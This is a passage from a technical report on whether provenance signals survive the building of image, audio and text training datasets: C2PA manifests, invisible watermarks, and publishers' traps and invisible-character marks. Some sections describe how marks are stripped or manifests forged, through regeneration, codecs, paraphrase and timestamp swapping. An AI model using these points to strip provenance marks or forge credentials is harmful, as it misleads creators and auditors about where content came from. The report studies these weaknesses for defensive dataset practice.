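The lookup works only if the provider stored the manifest, the watermark is still readable, the repository is online and accepts the request, and the checker knows which repository to query. C2PA maintains a public list of soft-binding methods, whose entries can include the address of a lookup service. But it runs no central repository, and its 2025 paper calls decentralised lookup "an open area of discussion". Repository operators set their own privacy rules, and C2PA recommends letting creators decide which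 of their manifests the public can search.

Whether a bulk scraper could do this depends mainly on where the watermark is decoded. C2PA's lookup interface lets a checker either decode it locally and send only the identifier, or send the whole image to the service. A hypothetical scraper has a billion images, 1% of them with a readable watermark, and uses one repository that answers 100 queries a second. If it decodes locally, it needs ten million queries, which take about 28 hours. If it sends every image, the queries take almost four months. Some decoders on C2PA's list are open source and would allow local decoding, but a proprietary one may not.

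Fingerprints suit bulk work less well. They need no watermark, but they return near matches, and C2PA recommends that a person review each manifest found this way. Reviewing ten million matches at ten seconds each would take one person working full time about 14 years. A dataset builder could accept the closest matches automatically and tolerate some errors. That is reasonable for filtering, but much less so for accusing a company of using someone's pictures.

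Recovering credentials looks practical for a dispute over a few thousand images, or for providers with a public decoder and a cooperative repository, but it is not yet a general method for web-scale collections.

### How far to trust a manifest that survives

In April 2026 Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. The team is from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with a co-author from the US National Security Agency. They examined the specifications, several checking tools and the programme that certifies C2PA products. They conclude that C2PA fails to achieve its own two security goals, which are to detect tampering with the manifest and changes to the protected parts of the file.

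Their most serious finding concerns stolen or misused keys. A certificate authority can revoke a certificate when its key is no longer safe, but C2PA doesn't require checkers to look for revocations. For example, the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature as valid, while another certified tool called it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

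Timestamps have a different weakness. An attacker can replace one with another without invalidating the signature, because the outside service's timestamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. The team found this with formal methods, a mathematical analysis of which facts the two sides of a protocol can be sure they agree on. This matters to dataset builders who treat pictures from before the spread of image generators as human-made, because a C2PA timestamp alone is poor evidence that a picture is that old.

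The hard binding also has gaps, because signing software can exclude parts of a file from the hash, for instance so that a photographer can later delete a location for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone excludes the GPS position, and when the researchers changed the position in one of its photos, the checking tool didn't detect it. The picture data remained protected, so this problem matters more for what a dataset records about a photo than for determining whether the photo is synthetic.

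Certificate expiry is likely to cause the most trouble in training data, since it requires no attacker. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. In its security document for version 2.0, C2PA had promised that manifests could be validated "indefinitely", whatever later happened to the certificate. According to its 2025 paper, however, a manifest without a trusted timestamp becomes invalid when the certificate expires. Software can add a timestamp later, but only before the expiry date.

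Scraped collections stay in use for years, so a file that passes a manifest check on the day of the crawl can fail when an auditor checks it later. Dataset builders can reduce this problem by checking manifests on collection and storing the result, the date, and the tool and its version with each manifest. The tool matters because Golaszewski and colleagues found that some certified checkers gave conflicting results for the same image, including on whether AI had made it.

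C2PA defends some of the same design choices in its 2025 paper, which predates the analysis. It argues that X.509 certificates have been in wide use for more than 30 years and that PDF signatures rely on them in the same way. This largely doesn't address the security team's criticism, because the team accepts that the underlying cryptography is well tested and objects to how C2PA has combined the pieces. C2PA also recommends that signing software record the certificate's status at the time of signing, but that record can't show a later revocation, as in Nikon's case.

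C2PA says its conformance programme gives assurance that products follow the specification and meet security requirements. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that certification relies largely on companies' own reports, without examination of source code, and that the programme sets no security requirements for checkers. The contradictory results from certified tools support the researchers' account.

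Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from early 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the team's suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the team's remaining concerns. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Forgery matters less when C2PA is used to sort training images, because one forged manifest among millions does little harm. This use becomes risky if a dataset treats "signed by a camera" as proof of human origin, since people would then have a reason to forge manifests in bulk.

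In 2025 RAND, a US research organisation, published a commentary with a broader objection, *Overpromising on digital provenance and security*, by Locker, Heitzenrater and Helmus. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* cites it for the argument that a voluntary system can't be a sufficient defence against misinformation. C2PA agrees that the standard is "not a cure-all" and presents it as a complement to fact-checking and deepfake detection. The Post's test supports RAND's point about voluntary adoption, since platforms whose owners helped to run C2PA still removed its data, which better cryptography wouldn't have prevented.

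### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

The experiment described earlier used 500 watermarked AI images whose valid manifests mentioned only a human edit. It also tested whether software could catch this contradiction. The researchers sorted files by whether they had a valid manifest and whether they had a detectable watermark, then split those with both by whether the manifest disclosed AI.

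The watermark had 256 bits and counted as present when at least 75% of them matched. That threshold is eight standard deviations above chance, so false alarms should be extremely rare. Some images were compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing, and the worst-affected image still matched on 90% of its bits. The combined check put all 3,500 test files in the right group.

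By contrast, Content Credentials Verify reads only the manifest. It is a public website from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which makes software for the C2PA standard. The site labelled the same AI image as AI-generated or as human-edited, depending on which manifest the researchers had attached. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the issuer of their certificate, and a certificate from a trusted authority would have prevented that warning.

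The researchers write that the specification allows a signer to leave out the AI disclosure. C2PA guidance calls for a source type when software creates new content, but the misleading manifest described an edit, so it didn't need one. An ordinary editing program could produce the same result without anyone intending to deceive, because it isn't required to check for a watermark before signing.

The perfect score shows that software can reliably detect when signals disagree, which is easier than determining which signal is correct. Every contradictory file in the experiment was an AI image with a misleading manifest. Real collections will also contain genuine photographs that carry a watermark after a trivial AI edit, and the combined check would group them with the AI images.

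Another flaw in the grouping for this purpose is that it counts any file with a valid manifest and no detectable watermark as "authenticated content", even if the manifest identifies the file as AI-generated. An AI picture with a valid manifest would end up in that group if its watermark were no longer detectable. A dataset builder should therefore set a picture aside if either the manifest or the watermark discloses AI generation, and send pictures with conflicting signals for closer review if there are few enough to check.

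## Preparing image and audio datasets without losing marks

A platform may have re-encoded a picture before a crawler finds it. The dataset builder's software then usually re-encodes it again, and common default settings can discard a credential that survived until then.

### From a list of links to a folder of pictures

Many large image datasets are shared as lists of links, without the pictures. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image links and captions. Its curators took the links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and anyone who wants to train on CommonPool has to download the pictures again.

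img2dataset is a free tool for this job. It downloads each picture, resizes it, saves it as a new file and packs the results into archives. One machine can process about 100 million pictures in 20 hours. These are the settings that matter most for provenance signals:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `image_size`, `resize_mode` | 256 × 256 pixels, with white borders | Changes the picture data, so a hard binding no longer matches |
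| `encode_format`, `encode_quality` | JPEG, quality 95 | Writes a new file |
| `extract_exif` | On | Copies EXIF fields into a separate file |
| `compute_hash` | SHA-256 | Records a hash of the original download |
| `skip_reencode` | Off | When on, avoids re-encoding a picture that needs no resizing |
| `disable_all_reencoding` | Off | When on, keeps every file exactly as downloaded |

The default settings turn the harbour picture into a small new JPEG, and the documentation describes no step that would copy a manifest across. The EXIF fields go into a side file, along with the picture's link, caption and original dimensions. The documentation doesn't mention IPTC or XMP fields, which could matter because Meta puts its AI label in a plain IPTC field. A builder should test whether that label reaches the side file before relying on it.

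Image generators typically train on pixels and captions, so they don't learn from metadata in a side file either, though it can help with filtering and audits. The metadata is also lost if someone shares the images without the side file.

Server headers may also be lost. img2dataset reads them to skip images whose websites opt out of AI use, but its documentation doesn't list them among the fields it saves. If a publisher stores a manifest separately from the image and sends the manifest's address in a header, the dataset builder will need other software to record that address.

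Keeping the original files avoids most of these losses. The documentation recommends turning off all re-encoding only for people who will process the images with another program and have plenty of storage. Its figures imply that an average original takes about 130 kilobytes and a resized copy about 30. A billion images would take about 130 terabytes as originals and about 30 as resized copies.

### What the CommonPool study found

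Lee and colleagues looked for copyright notices in 4.8 million CommonPool images with English captions. They found notices in the EXIF data of 2.3% of the images, the captions of 0.2%, and the visible text of 0.1%. A sample ten times larger gave almost the same percentages. By extrapolation, about 122 million English-captioned samples in the full collection may have a notice.

The results show that embedded metadata can survive publication and download, although a copyright notice doesn't indicate whether AI made a picture. They don't show how many notices websites had already removed. The three searches found largely different images, and by the study's counts, about 88% of the images with a notice had it only in their EXIF data. A model trained on just the pictures and captions would receive none of those notices, even if the builder had saved them all in separate files.

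Visible watermarks, such as a photo agency's name across a picture, were more common. The researchers labelled 955 random CommonPool images by hand and found watermarks on 106, or 11%. They then tested four automatic detectors. The detectors' F1 scores, which combine the share of marked images found with the share of flags that were correct, ranged from 66% to 97% on a standard test set but only 19% to 55% on the scraped images.

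Part of the drop was predictable, because half the images in the standard set had watermarks, and false alarms make up a larger share of flags when watermarked images are rarer. But the detectors also wrongly flagged a larger share of clean images, often because they classified ordinary text as a watermark. The detector that scored best on CommonPool wrongly flagged about 7% of the clean images there, compared with 0.4% in the standard set.

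This weakness affects existing filters. The older LAION-5B dataset came with an estimated probability that each image had a visible watermark, and its LAION-Aesthetic subset excludes images based on that estimate. Lee and colleagues checked 1,308 LAION-5B images at the usual threshold of 0.5. Only 34% of the flagged images had a watermark, and the score missed about half of the watermarked ones, so a filter at that threshold would discard many clean images and keep many watermarked ones.

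### How an invisible watermark works

An invisible watermark needs a matching decoder, so these detectors can't find it. Google DeepMind's system is the best-documented one in wide use. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image* that the system adds the mark after another model has finished the picture. An encoder network changes the pixels slightly, and a decoder network scores whether a picture contains the mark. The decoder can also read a message of many bits.

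The developers train the two networks together. They let the encoder mark a picture, apply a random edit such as a crop or compression, and ask the decoder whether the result carries a mark. They do the same with unmarked pictures. Training adjusts both networks to

minimise the average of L(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + L(g(τ(x)), unmarked), while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

In this formula, x is a picture, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ the random edit. L measures how wrong the decoder's output is, and d measures how different the marked picture looks from the original. The limit ε sets how visible the mark may be. Raising it makes the mark easier to detect after an edit, but also easier for people to notice. A longer message makes the task harder.

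Compression can remove a watermark along with the detail that people are least likely to miss. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) explains that JPEG compression and blurring discard faint, fine detail, which is also the easiest place to hide a mark. Training the watermark encoder with compressed images pushes it to use features that better withstand compression. But training covers only the edits that developers choose, so a dataset builder can't assume that a mark will survive an unusual processing step.

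Other methods add the watermark while the model generates the picture. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps to make a picture. Tree-Ring, a research method, puts a pattern in the starting noise. To find the mark, the detector runs the process backwards and looks for the pattern in the noise.

### Survival under ordinary editing

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 kinds of edit and set the detection threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marked photographs when the strength of each edit varied at random, and 99.72% when every edit was at its harshest. It did worst on combinations of edits, detecting 98.06% of marked photographs after the harshest of them.

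The best competing method, Meta's WAM, averaged 90.6% with random edit strengths and 83.4% with the harshest. Averages can hide a serious weakness. StegaStamp, an older research method, detected every picture after the "quality" edits but only about 15% after the harshest spatial edits (changes to a picture's geometry), so it would be of little use to a builder who crops pictures.

Google tested its own product on edits it had selected during development, which probably favours SynthID-O. The test also used 512 by 512 pixel pictures. SynthID-O still did well at the photographs' native sizes, which averaged 469 by 387 pixels, but the published averages don't include a separate figure for pictures shrunk to 256 by 256, the default size in img2dataset.

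Extreme shrinking can destroy a mark. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that when marked pictures were reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, Tree-Ring survived but three other marks didn't. Few dataset builders would shrink pictures that far, so a test at the size they intend to store would be more useful.

Evidence on screenshots comes mostly from simulations. In the experiment with contradictory credentials described earlier, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* simulated a screenshot by shrinking the image to 75% of its size, saving it as a JPEG at quality 70 and enlarging it again. The watermark survived this, JPEG compression at quality 80 and a 10% crop. A real screenshot may damage the watermark more, because it can also change the colours or include part of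 the surrounding page.

Several mild edits can do more harm than one. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared two 64-bit marks on 50,000 generated pictures. The first, which changed pixels, kept 99.9% of its bits after compression and 97.3% after combined edits. The second, which was added to the model's compressed version of the picture before the model turned it into pixels, kept 99.2% after compression but only 84.3% after combined edits. By the one-in-a-million rule explained earlier, a detector needs 51 of the 64 bits, or 80%. An average of 84.3% is close enough to that limit that many individual pictures could fall below it.

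*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader comparison, covering 32 watermarks, 34 kinds of edit or attack, and more than 2.8 million processed images. In its tests, some marks that withstand ordinary edits were highly vulnerable when another watermark was added on top. This supports the Microsoft study's warning about files that pass through several marking tools. If someone generates a picture with one company's model and edits it with another's, the picture could reach a dataset with only the newer mark readable.

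Comparing figures across these studies is risky. *WARP* sets its thresholds using the coin-flip assumption described earlier, but Gowal and colleagues reject that assumption and measure false positives on actual pictures instead. Edits with the same name aren't always comparable either, because "JPEG quality 50" does different amounts of damage depending on the software and the picture, as *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* points out.

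Earlier benchmarks were narrower. Kutter and Petitcolas proposed a standard set of edits but didn't compare particular watermarks. WAVES later tested three watermarks against 20 attacks, and W-Bench tested 11 watermarks against 13 attacks. These older results are useful as history, but they omit many of the marks in the 2026 comparison.

### Encoding pictures as latents

Many image generators train on latents instead of pixels. A latent is a smaller grid of numbers that an autoencoder makes by compressing a picture. The generator learns to produce latents, and a second part of the autoencoder turns them back into pictures. Builders may store the latents so that they don't have to compress the pictures again during training.

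A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has three values per pixel, or 786,432 values. A latent of 64 by 64 by 4 has 16,384, one forty-eighth as many. One of the models that Rebuffi and colleagues used has even smaller latents of 8 by 8 by 128, or 8,192 values. The autoencoder learns to keep what it needs to rebuild a picture that looks right, and an invisible mark doesn't affect how the picture looks.

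Whether a mark survives depends on its design. Meintz and colleagues passed marked pictures through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open-weight image generator, then tried to detect the marks in the rebuilt pictures. The detection rate for a mark called Recipe fell from 100% to 1%, which is chance level at the false-positive rate they used. Four other marks, including Tree-Ring, still had perfect detection scores.

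One of those four, the researchers' own WIAR, did worse in another test in the same paper. After the same autoencoder, detection ranged from 54% to 88%, depending on which model had made the pictures. The perfect score may therefore not hold for every picture or setting.

A model may also not learn a mark that survives the encoder. None of the four marks was detectable in the output of a latent diffusion model trained on the marked pictures, although Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *HMARK*, have since proposed a mark designed to remain detectable in a model's output.

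Some newer generators use image tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of visual codes, instead of continuous latents. Meintz and colleagues tested Recipe and two other marks, RivaGAN and ZoDiac, with the encoders of two such generators. Detection fell from 100% to 1% or less in every case. Even without a watermark, the conversion between tokens and images isn't exactly reversible. When the researchers converted pictures from one family of generators back into tokens, only about 65% matched the originals.

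SynthID may do better, since Gowal and colleagues report making it robust to regeneration by similar off-the-shelf autoencoders, but they give no separate detection rate. A builder should run detectors before encoding, because anyone who keeps only latents must decode them into images before an ordinary watermark detector can read them, and the encoder may already have erased the mark.

### Neural audio codecs

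Audio datasets have a similar problem. A neural codec is a network that compresses sound into a short series of codes and generates new sound from them. Speech generators and audio language models also use these codes as tokens, according to *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026). Unlike MP3, which removes detail from a recording, a neural codec rebuilds the recording, so the new version may sound right but lack the watermark.

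*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela et al., 2026) measured the difference on 1,000 speech recordings. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1% for two established marks and a new one trained to withstand two codecs, Mimi and SNAC. The bitrate, in kilobits per second (kbps), measures how much data the compressed sound uses.

| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | New mark |
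|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| MP3, 32 kbps | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| DAC, 8 kbps | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| EnCodec, 12 kbps | 99% | 3% | 98% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 63% | 1% | 98% |
| SpeechTokenizer, 4 kbps | 2% | 2% | 63% |
| NanoCodec, 1.9 kbps | 1% | 0% | 77% |
| Mimi, 1.1 kbps | 1% | 0% | 84% |
| SNAC, 1 kbps | 1% | 1% | 80% |

The established marks survived MP3 perfectly but nearly disappeared after the lowest-bitrate codecs. Surviving MP3 is therefore weak evidence that a mark will survive conversion to tokens. *NeuMark* (2026) found the same pattern: both marks were competitive under ordinary signal processing but much weaker after neural codecs.

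Training the new mark with codecs helped, even against some codecs not used in training, such as NanoCodec. The tradeoff was that the new mark was weaker than AudioSeal after MP3 compression. Detection also fell to 51% after two randomly chosen neural codecs in a row and to 22% after three.

Repeated passes through the same codec can also damage watermarks. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that after four passes through EnCodec at 24 kbps, detectors found AudioSeal in 11.2% of recordings and WavMark in none. DeltaMark, a mark designed for codecs, was still detectable in 89.3%, but the success rate for recovering its message was only 24.6%. A dataset builder could therefore detect a mark but be unable to read the identifier that leads to the recording's stored credential.

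These tests used research marks. They don't show how well the SynthID watermark in commercial audio would survive.

### Deliberate regeneration

People can defeat many watermarks by having another generative model rebuild the picture. In one test by Meintz and colleagues, this cut WIAR's detection rate from 94–99% to 4–18%. Gowal and colleagues don't claim that SynthID can withstand every such attack. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks too expensive to carry out at scale.

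A builder can cause similar damage by accident, for example by using a generative model to sharpen or enlarge low-quality pictures. Reading the marks first avoids the problem.

### What to record at download time

Going back for lost evidence often fails. In CommonPool's smallest release, only 9.8 million of 12.8 million pictures were still available when Lee and colleagues tried to download them, and a working link may now lead to a different picture. A builder can record the following while the original file is still at hand:

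- The address of the web page as well as the picture's own link, with the date and the server's headers. CommonPool gives only the picture's link. For about 46% of the samples from its 50 largest domains, that link leads to a content delivery network or a web host, which may say nothing about who published the picture. Lee and colleagues recommend that future datasets include the page address.
- All embedded metadata, including the IPTC and XMP fields, and the result of a credential check.
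- The raw score, not just a yes or no, from every available watermark detector, run on the full-size original, with the detector's version. Detection can be slow at this scale, but Gowal and colleagues describe using a fast, less robust decoder first and a slower one afterwards.
- A hash and a content fingerprint of the original, to match exact and resized copies found later.
- Every later change, including the new size, the compression quality and the name and version of any latent encoder or audio codec.

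Each record needs an identifier that stays with the item through filtering, storage and encoding. When deduplication removes a copy, the builder should add its record to the remaining copy's record, since the deleted file may have been the only one with a credential.

Builders who can't afford to keep every original can keep those with credentials. If 0.22% of a billion pictures had them, the rate IPTC found in its July crawl of news sites, those originals would take up about 290 gigabytes at the average file size. A random sample of another million originals would add about 130 gigabytes. When new detectors become available, such as the interoperable ones due under the EU Code in February 2027, the builder could use that sample to estimate how much of the collection carries a mark.

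## Preparing text datasets without losing marks

Extracting text from web pages removes the surrounding labels and metadata but doesn't change the wording. The later steps of ordinary preparation discard a lot of text but rarely change what they keep, so a watermark in the choice of words usually survives in the remaining passages.

### From a web page to tokens

Suppose a local news site publishes Claude's weather paragraph under a notice that AI helped to write it. Common Crawl archives the page in two formats. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains that WARC files hold the full HTML and request details, while WET files hold only text. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), three open training sets, C4, RedPajama and the first version of Dolma, started from WET files. Their builders therefore had no HTML to check for a machine-readable label.

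FineWeb instead extracted text from the WARC files with a program called trafilatura, because it left less menu text in the training data. Trafilatura may also drop a notice above the article.

The later steps affect each kind of mark differently:

| Step | Labels and metadata | Word-choice watermark | Marks that owners insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | HTML fields go, and visible notices may | Intact in the remaining text | Text hidden in the page's code may go |
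| Character normalisation | No further effect | Intact | Unusual characters may go |
| Language and quality filters | Lost with each rejected page | Lost with the page, weaker if single lines go | The same, and an odd-looking mark may cause the rejection |
| Deduplication | Details of other copies go unless the builder merges them | Intact in the remaining copy | Repeated strings may go |
| Splitting | The link to the source page may go | Spread over shorter pieces | A piece may hold only part of the mark |
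| Tokenisation | No further effect | Intact | Usually intact |

Extraction and filtering discard the most data. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a collection of German academic web pages built from 1.88 billion page captures. Of these, 58% were dropped because text extraction failed or the text was shorter than 300 characters. A short weather report could easily fall below that minimum.

The choice of extractor also affects which pages survive the later filters. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) ran three extractors on the same archived pages, applied the same filtering and deduplication to each result, and got different sets of pages.

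*GneissWeb* (2025) lists FineWeb's next steps. A blocklist removes adult sites, a classifier keeps pages with an English score of at least 0.65, and further rules remove low-quality and repetitive pages. The pipeline then deduplicates the remaining pages and applies most of C4's quality rules. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of the extracted documents pass the English threshold.

*ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of three datasets, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, on the same 18 million English pages. After deduplication, the C4 and FineWeb rules each left about 29% of the tokens, and the RefinedWeb rules left 40%. The rules are also crude, since a language model judged between 31% and 65% of the pages that each rule dropped to be worth keeping.

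These rules mostly accept or reject whole pages, but one C4 rule works line by line and keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark. It would remove an article's headline but barely affect a watermark in the article's text. It would also delete a random string a publisher had put on its own line, unless the string ended in punctuation. FineWeb leaves this rule out.

### Invisible marks from data owners

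Publishers and authors also mark their own text, so that they can later test whether a model trained on it. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, propose a mark that readers can't see, in work they first released in October 2025. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every written character, includes control and formatting characters that most programs don't display. The method uses 121 of them:

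1. A trusted third party gives the publisher a set of candidate marks, for example 100. The publisher picks one at random, records the choice in a form that nobody can change later, and never publishes the others.
2. Each mark has a "cue" of 20 invisible characters and a "reply" of 12. Software divides an article into chunks and inserts the characters between words in clusters of four. Most of the cue goes in one chunk, and the end of the cue and the reply go in the next.
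3. To test a model, the publisher prompts it with a chunk that contains the cue and with the start of the next chunk. A model that trained on the articles may continue with the reply. Software deletes the visible text from the answer and looks for the reply in what remains.
4. The publisher repeats the test with the 99 unused marks in the same articles and ranks all 100 by how often the model gave the matching reply.

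If a model never saw the articles, its ranking doesn't depend on which mark was published, so the published mark has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. This bound depends on choosing the mark at random in the first step. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) makes this argument for randomly chosen marks in general. The publisher needs only the model's answers, not its internal probabilities.

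Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on blog posts, poems or news articles. A typical training set had 1,000 documents, 40 of them marked. The test detected 96.7% of the marks, or 29 of 30, but with so few marks the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. The unused marks produced no replies in more than 100,000 prompts.

Success also requires enough marked documents. When Mistral was trained on blog posts, the share of prompts that produced the reply rose from 6% with 30 marked posts to 43% with 50. Several publishers can mark text in the same training set, since replies became more frequent as the number of different marks rose to 50.

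### Six rebuilt pipelines

Li and colleagues tested whether invisible characters would reach a training set by rebuilding the cleaning steps of C4, CCNet, the Pile, RedPajama, Dolma and FineWeb. They reused the official code where they could and wrote the missing parts from published descriptions. They ran 130 invisible characters, including the 121 their method uses, through each pipeline. The Pile's pipeline removed seven, and the other five removed none.

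The seven characters that cleaning removes are worth avoiding. If a publisher draws a 12-character reply at random from an alphabet of 121 characters that includes those seven, the reply will contain at least one of them about half the time. A model trained on the cleaned text would then learn a shorter reply than the one the publisher is looking for.

Nine of the ten tokenisers the researchers tested also recognised all 130 characters, and the other ignored six. Wikipedia and GitHub preserved every character, but Reddit and LinkedIn converted many to escape codes in the page source, which a scraper would have to convert back. At most 20 characters survived extraction from PDFs, and only two did when the document used Helvetica. Publishers of reports and academic papers therefore have far fewer characters to choose from.

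These results don't guarantee that marks will survive the private pipelines of AI companies, which rarely publish their cleaning rules. The open pipelines can also lose marks, because a quality filter can reject an entire marked document. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that rejection suits owners who don't want anyone to train on their work. It doesn't help an owner who agreed to some uses and wants evidence of others.

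A filter that measures how predictable or dense a text is would probably flag these documents and could reject them. Mistral's tokeniser uses four extra tokens for most of the invisible characters, so each cluster of four can add about 16 tokens. At the study's density of roughly one cluster every eight words, the invisible characters take up more tokens than the words do.

Some builders clean more strictly. *PLLuM* (2025) reports that the pipeline for a family of Polish language models rejected all documents with encoding failures or illegible symbols. Such a pipeline could plausibly treat clusters of invisible characters as an encoding failure. According to *LSHBloom* (2024), CCNet's deduplication step lowercases text and removes special Unicode characters before comparing it. The rebuilt CCNet pipeline still left every invisible character in its output, presumably because it cleans only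 a temporary copy for the comparison. A builder who saved the cleaned copy could erase the marks unintentionally.

Li and colleagues concede that a developer who knows about the marks can delete them with a simple rule. Paraphrasing the text, or translating it into another language and back, also removed all of them.

The evidence on training is narrower than the evidence on cleaning. The researchers used adapters, small sets of added parameters that leave the original model's weights unchanged, and make no claim about pretraining on web-scale data. A test can also fail if a chatbot filters its answers. When asked to repeat the 130 characters, ChatGPT's public interface returned only 32.

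### Repeated marks and deduplication

Older methods for data owners insert visible text or strings and rely on the model to memorise them. Models memorise text better when it appears more often in the training data, but deduplication is meant to remove repeated text.

In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) measured how often a passage must be repeated before it is possible to detect that a small model trained on it. They put nonsense passages, called traps, into public-domain books, and their partners trained CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on three trillion tokens that included the books. The researchers then compared how well the model predicted the traps with how well it predicted similar passages it had never seen. They reported AUC, the probability that a trap is scored as more likely to have been in the training data than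 an unseen passage, with 0.5 being chance.

A 100-token trap repeated 1,000 times in a book reached an AUC of 0.748. With 100 copies the AUC fell to 0.639, and with ten to 0.552. Short traps barely worked, with a 25-token trap reaching only 0.557 even with 1,000 copies. An AUC of 0.748 is a useful hint but weak evidence for accusing a company over one book.

A mark needs fewer copies to be detectable in a larger model. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, looked for long random-looking codes that happened to be in the training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. They compared the model's predictions for each code with those for new random codes. Detection was reliable for codes that occurred more than about 90 times, and some 128-character codes gave very strong results with only 12 occurrences. Two long codes that occurred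 many times gave weak results because most copies were in the same document, so a publisher should spread a mark across many pages.

In the same researchers' training experiments, more unmarked data weakened the marks and a larger model strengthened them. Their BLOOM results also show that repeated strings can get through a real pipeline.

Whether deduplication removes a mark depends on the unit that it compares. MinHash, a widely used method, looks for whole documents that are nearly the same. It estimates their similarity s, the share of distinct word sequences in the two documents that both contain. With the settings that Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, report for their web dataset, the probability of catching a pair is

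P = 1 − (1 − s⁹)¹⁴.

This gives about 3% for a similarity of 0.5, 44% for 0.7 and 99.9% for 0.9. Two different 1,000-word articles that share a 100-word trap have a similarity of about 0.05, so MinHash will almost never remove either. But it will nearly always treat a marked article and an unmarked copy of it as duplicates, and it may keep the unmarked one.

Some pipelines look for duplicates in units smaller than a document. CCNet compares text between line breaks, so a repeated trap on its own line counts as a duplicate however long the surrounding article is. The RefinedWeb pipeline removed passages that recurred word for word, with a threshold of 50 tokens. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) notes that this step removed every copy of a repeated passage, whereas MinHash keeps one copy of a duplicate document. A trap repeated word for word would therefore disappear completely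 if it met the threshold.

Meeus and colleagues knew about this weakness but argued in 2024 that most deduplication compared whole documents and that comparing passages took a great deal of computation. That argument is weaker now, because *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing identical documents, near-identical documents and then repeated passages from a web corpus that still had 9.7 billion documents afterward.

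The number of copies left after deduplication also depends on which documents are compared. FineWeb runs MinHash separately on each Common Crawl snapshot, so a page that stays online for years can contribute a copy from each one. Hojel and colleagues removed identical documents across all 101 snapshots in their dataset, which leaves one copy of an unchanged page.

In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of mark against deduplication, using 10 million tokens from Dolma. A filter for repeated passages removed about half of 25 identical 100-token passages. It missed ten copies of a random string because the string had only ten characters, far below the filter's threshold. A filter for near-identical documents caught none of the marks. The researchers then built a filter for frequent phrases with unusual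 predictability, and it easily distinguished the identical passages and the random strings from ordinary text.

### Marks that vary from copy to copy

The mark that passed all three filters was a made-up fact. Cui and colleagues invented a dish called Heritage Pie, supposedly from Argentina and made with pheasant, and had a language model describe it in many ways. The longest shared phrase the filter found was "The Heritage Pie is a", which is too short and ordinary to remove.

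They then continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of ordinary text plus 1,000 documents about the pie, and afterwards fine-tuned it to answer trivia questions. The model gave the invented details correctly 76.5% of the time, far more often than chance. The tester only has to ask ordinary questions and read the answers. But the method requires a publisher to put false statements on its website. The researchers propose hiding these from human readers and argue that only unauthorised scrapers would collect them, but authorised scrapers could collect them too.

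Hidden text may also be lost after a page is crawled. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that the kind of crawler Common Crawl uses had retrieved it. But ReScraper, for example, starts from the visible text of each page, so it may never receive a hidden trap. An owner who relies on hidden text should also run the page through common extractors to check that the text survives.

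Changing each copy of a trap slightly can protect it from deduplication without adding false facts. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned CroissantLLM on books that each contained ten copies of a 100-token trap. Identical copies gave an AUC of 0.90. Replacing four tokens in each copy reduced it only to 0.87, and replacing 32 reduced it to 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. If the four replacements are evenly spaced, the copies typically share no passage of 50 tokens, so a deduplication filter with that threshold does not remove them.

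Deduplication has also become more flexible. Olmo 3's last step removes short unique fragments between repeated passages, which would catch some altered traps. Traps with evenly spaced changes may still escape if every unchanged stretch between them is too short to trigger removal. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) avoids repeated passages. Its method makes small edits so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often than usual.

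An AI company's word-choice watermark has a similar advantage. It favours different words in different passages, so deduplication has no fixed string to find.

### Excerpts and mixed pages

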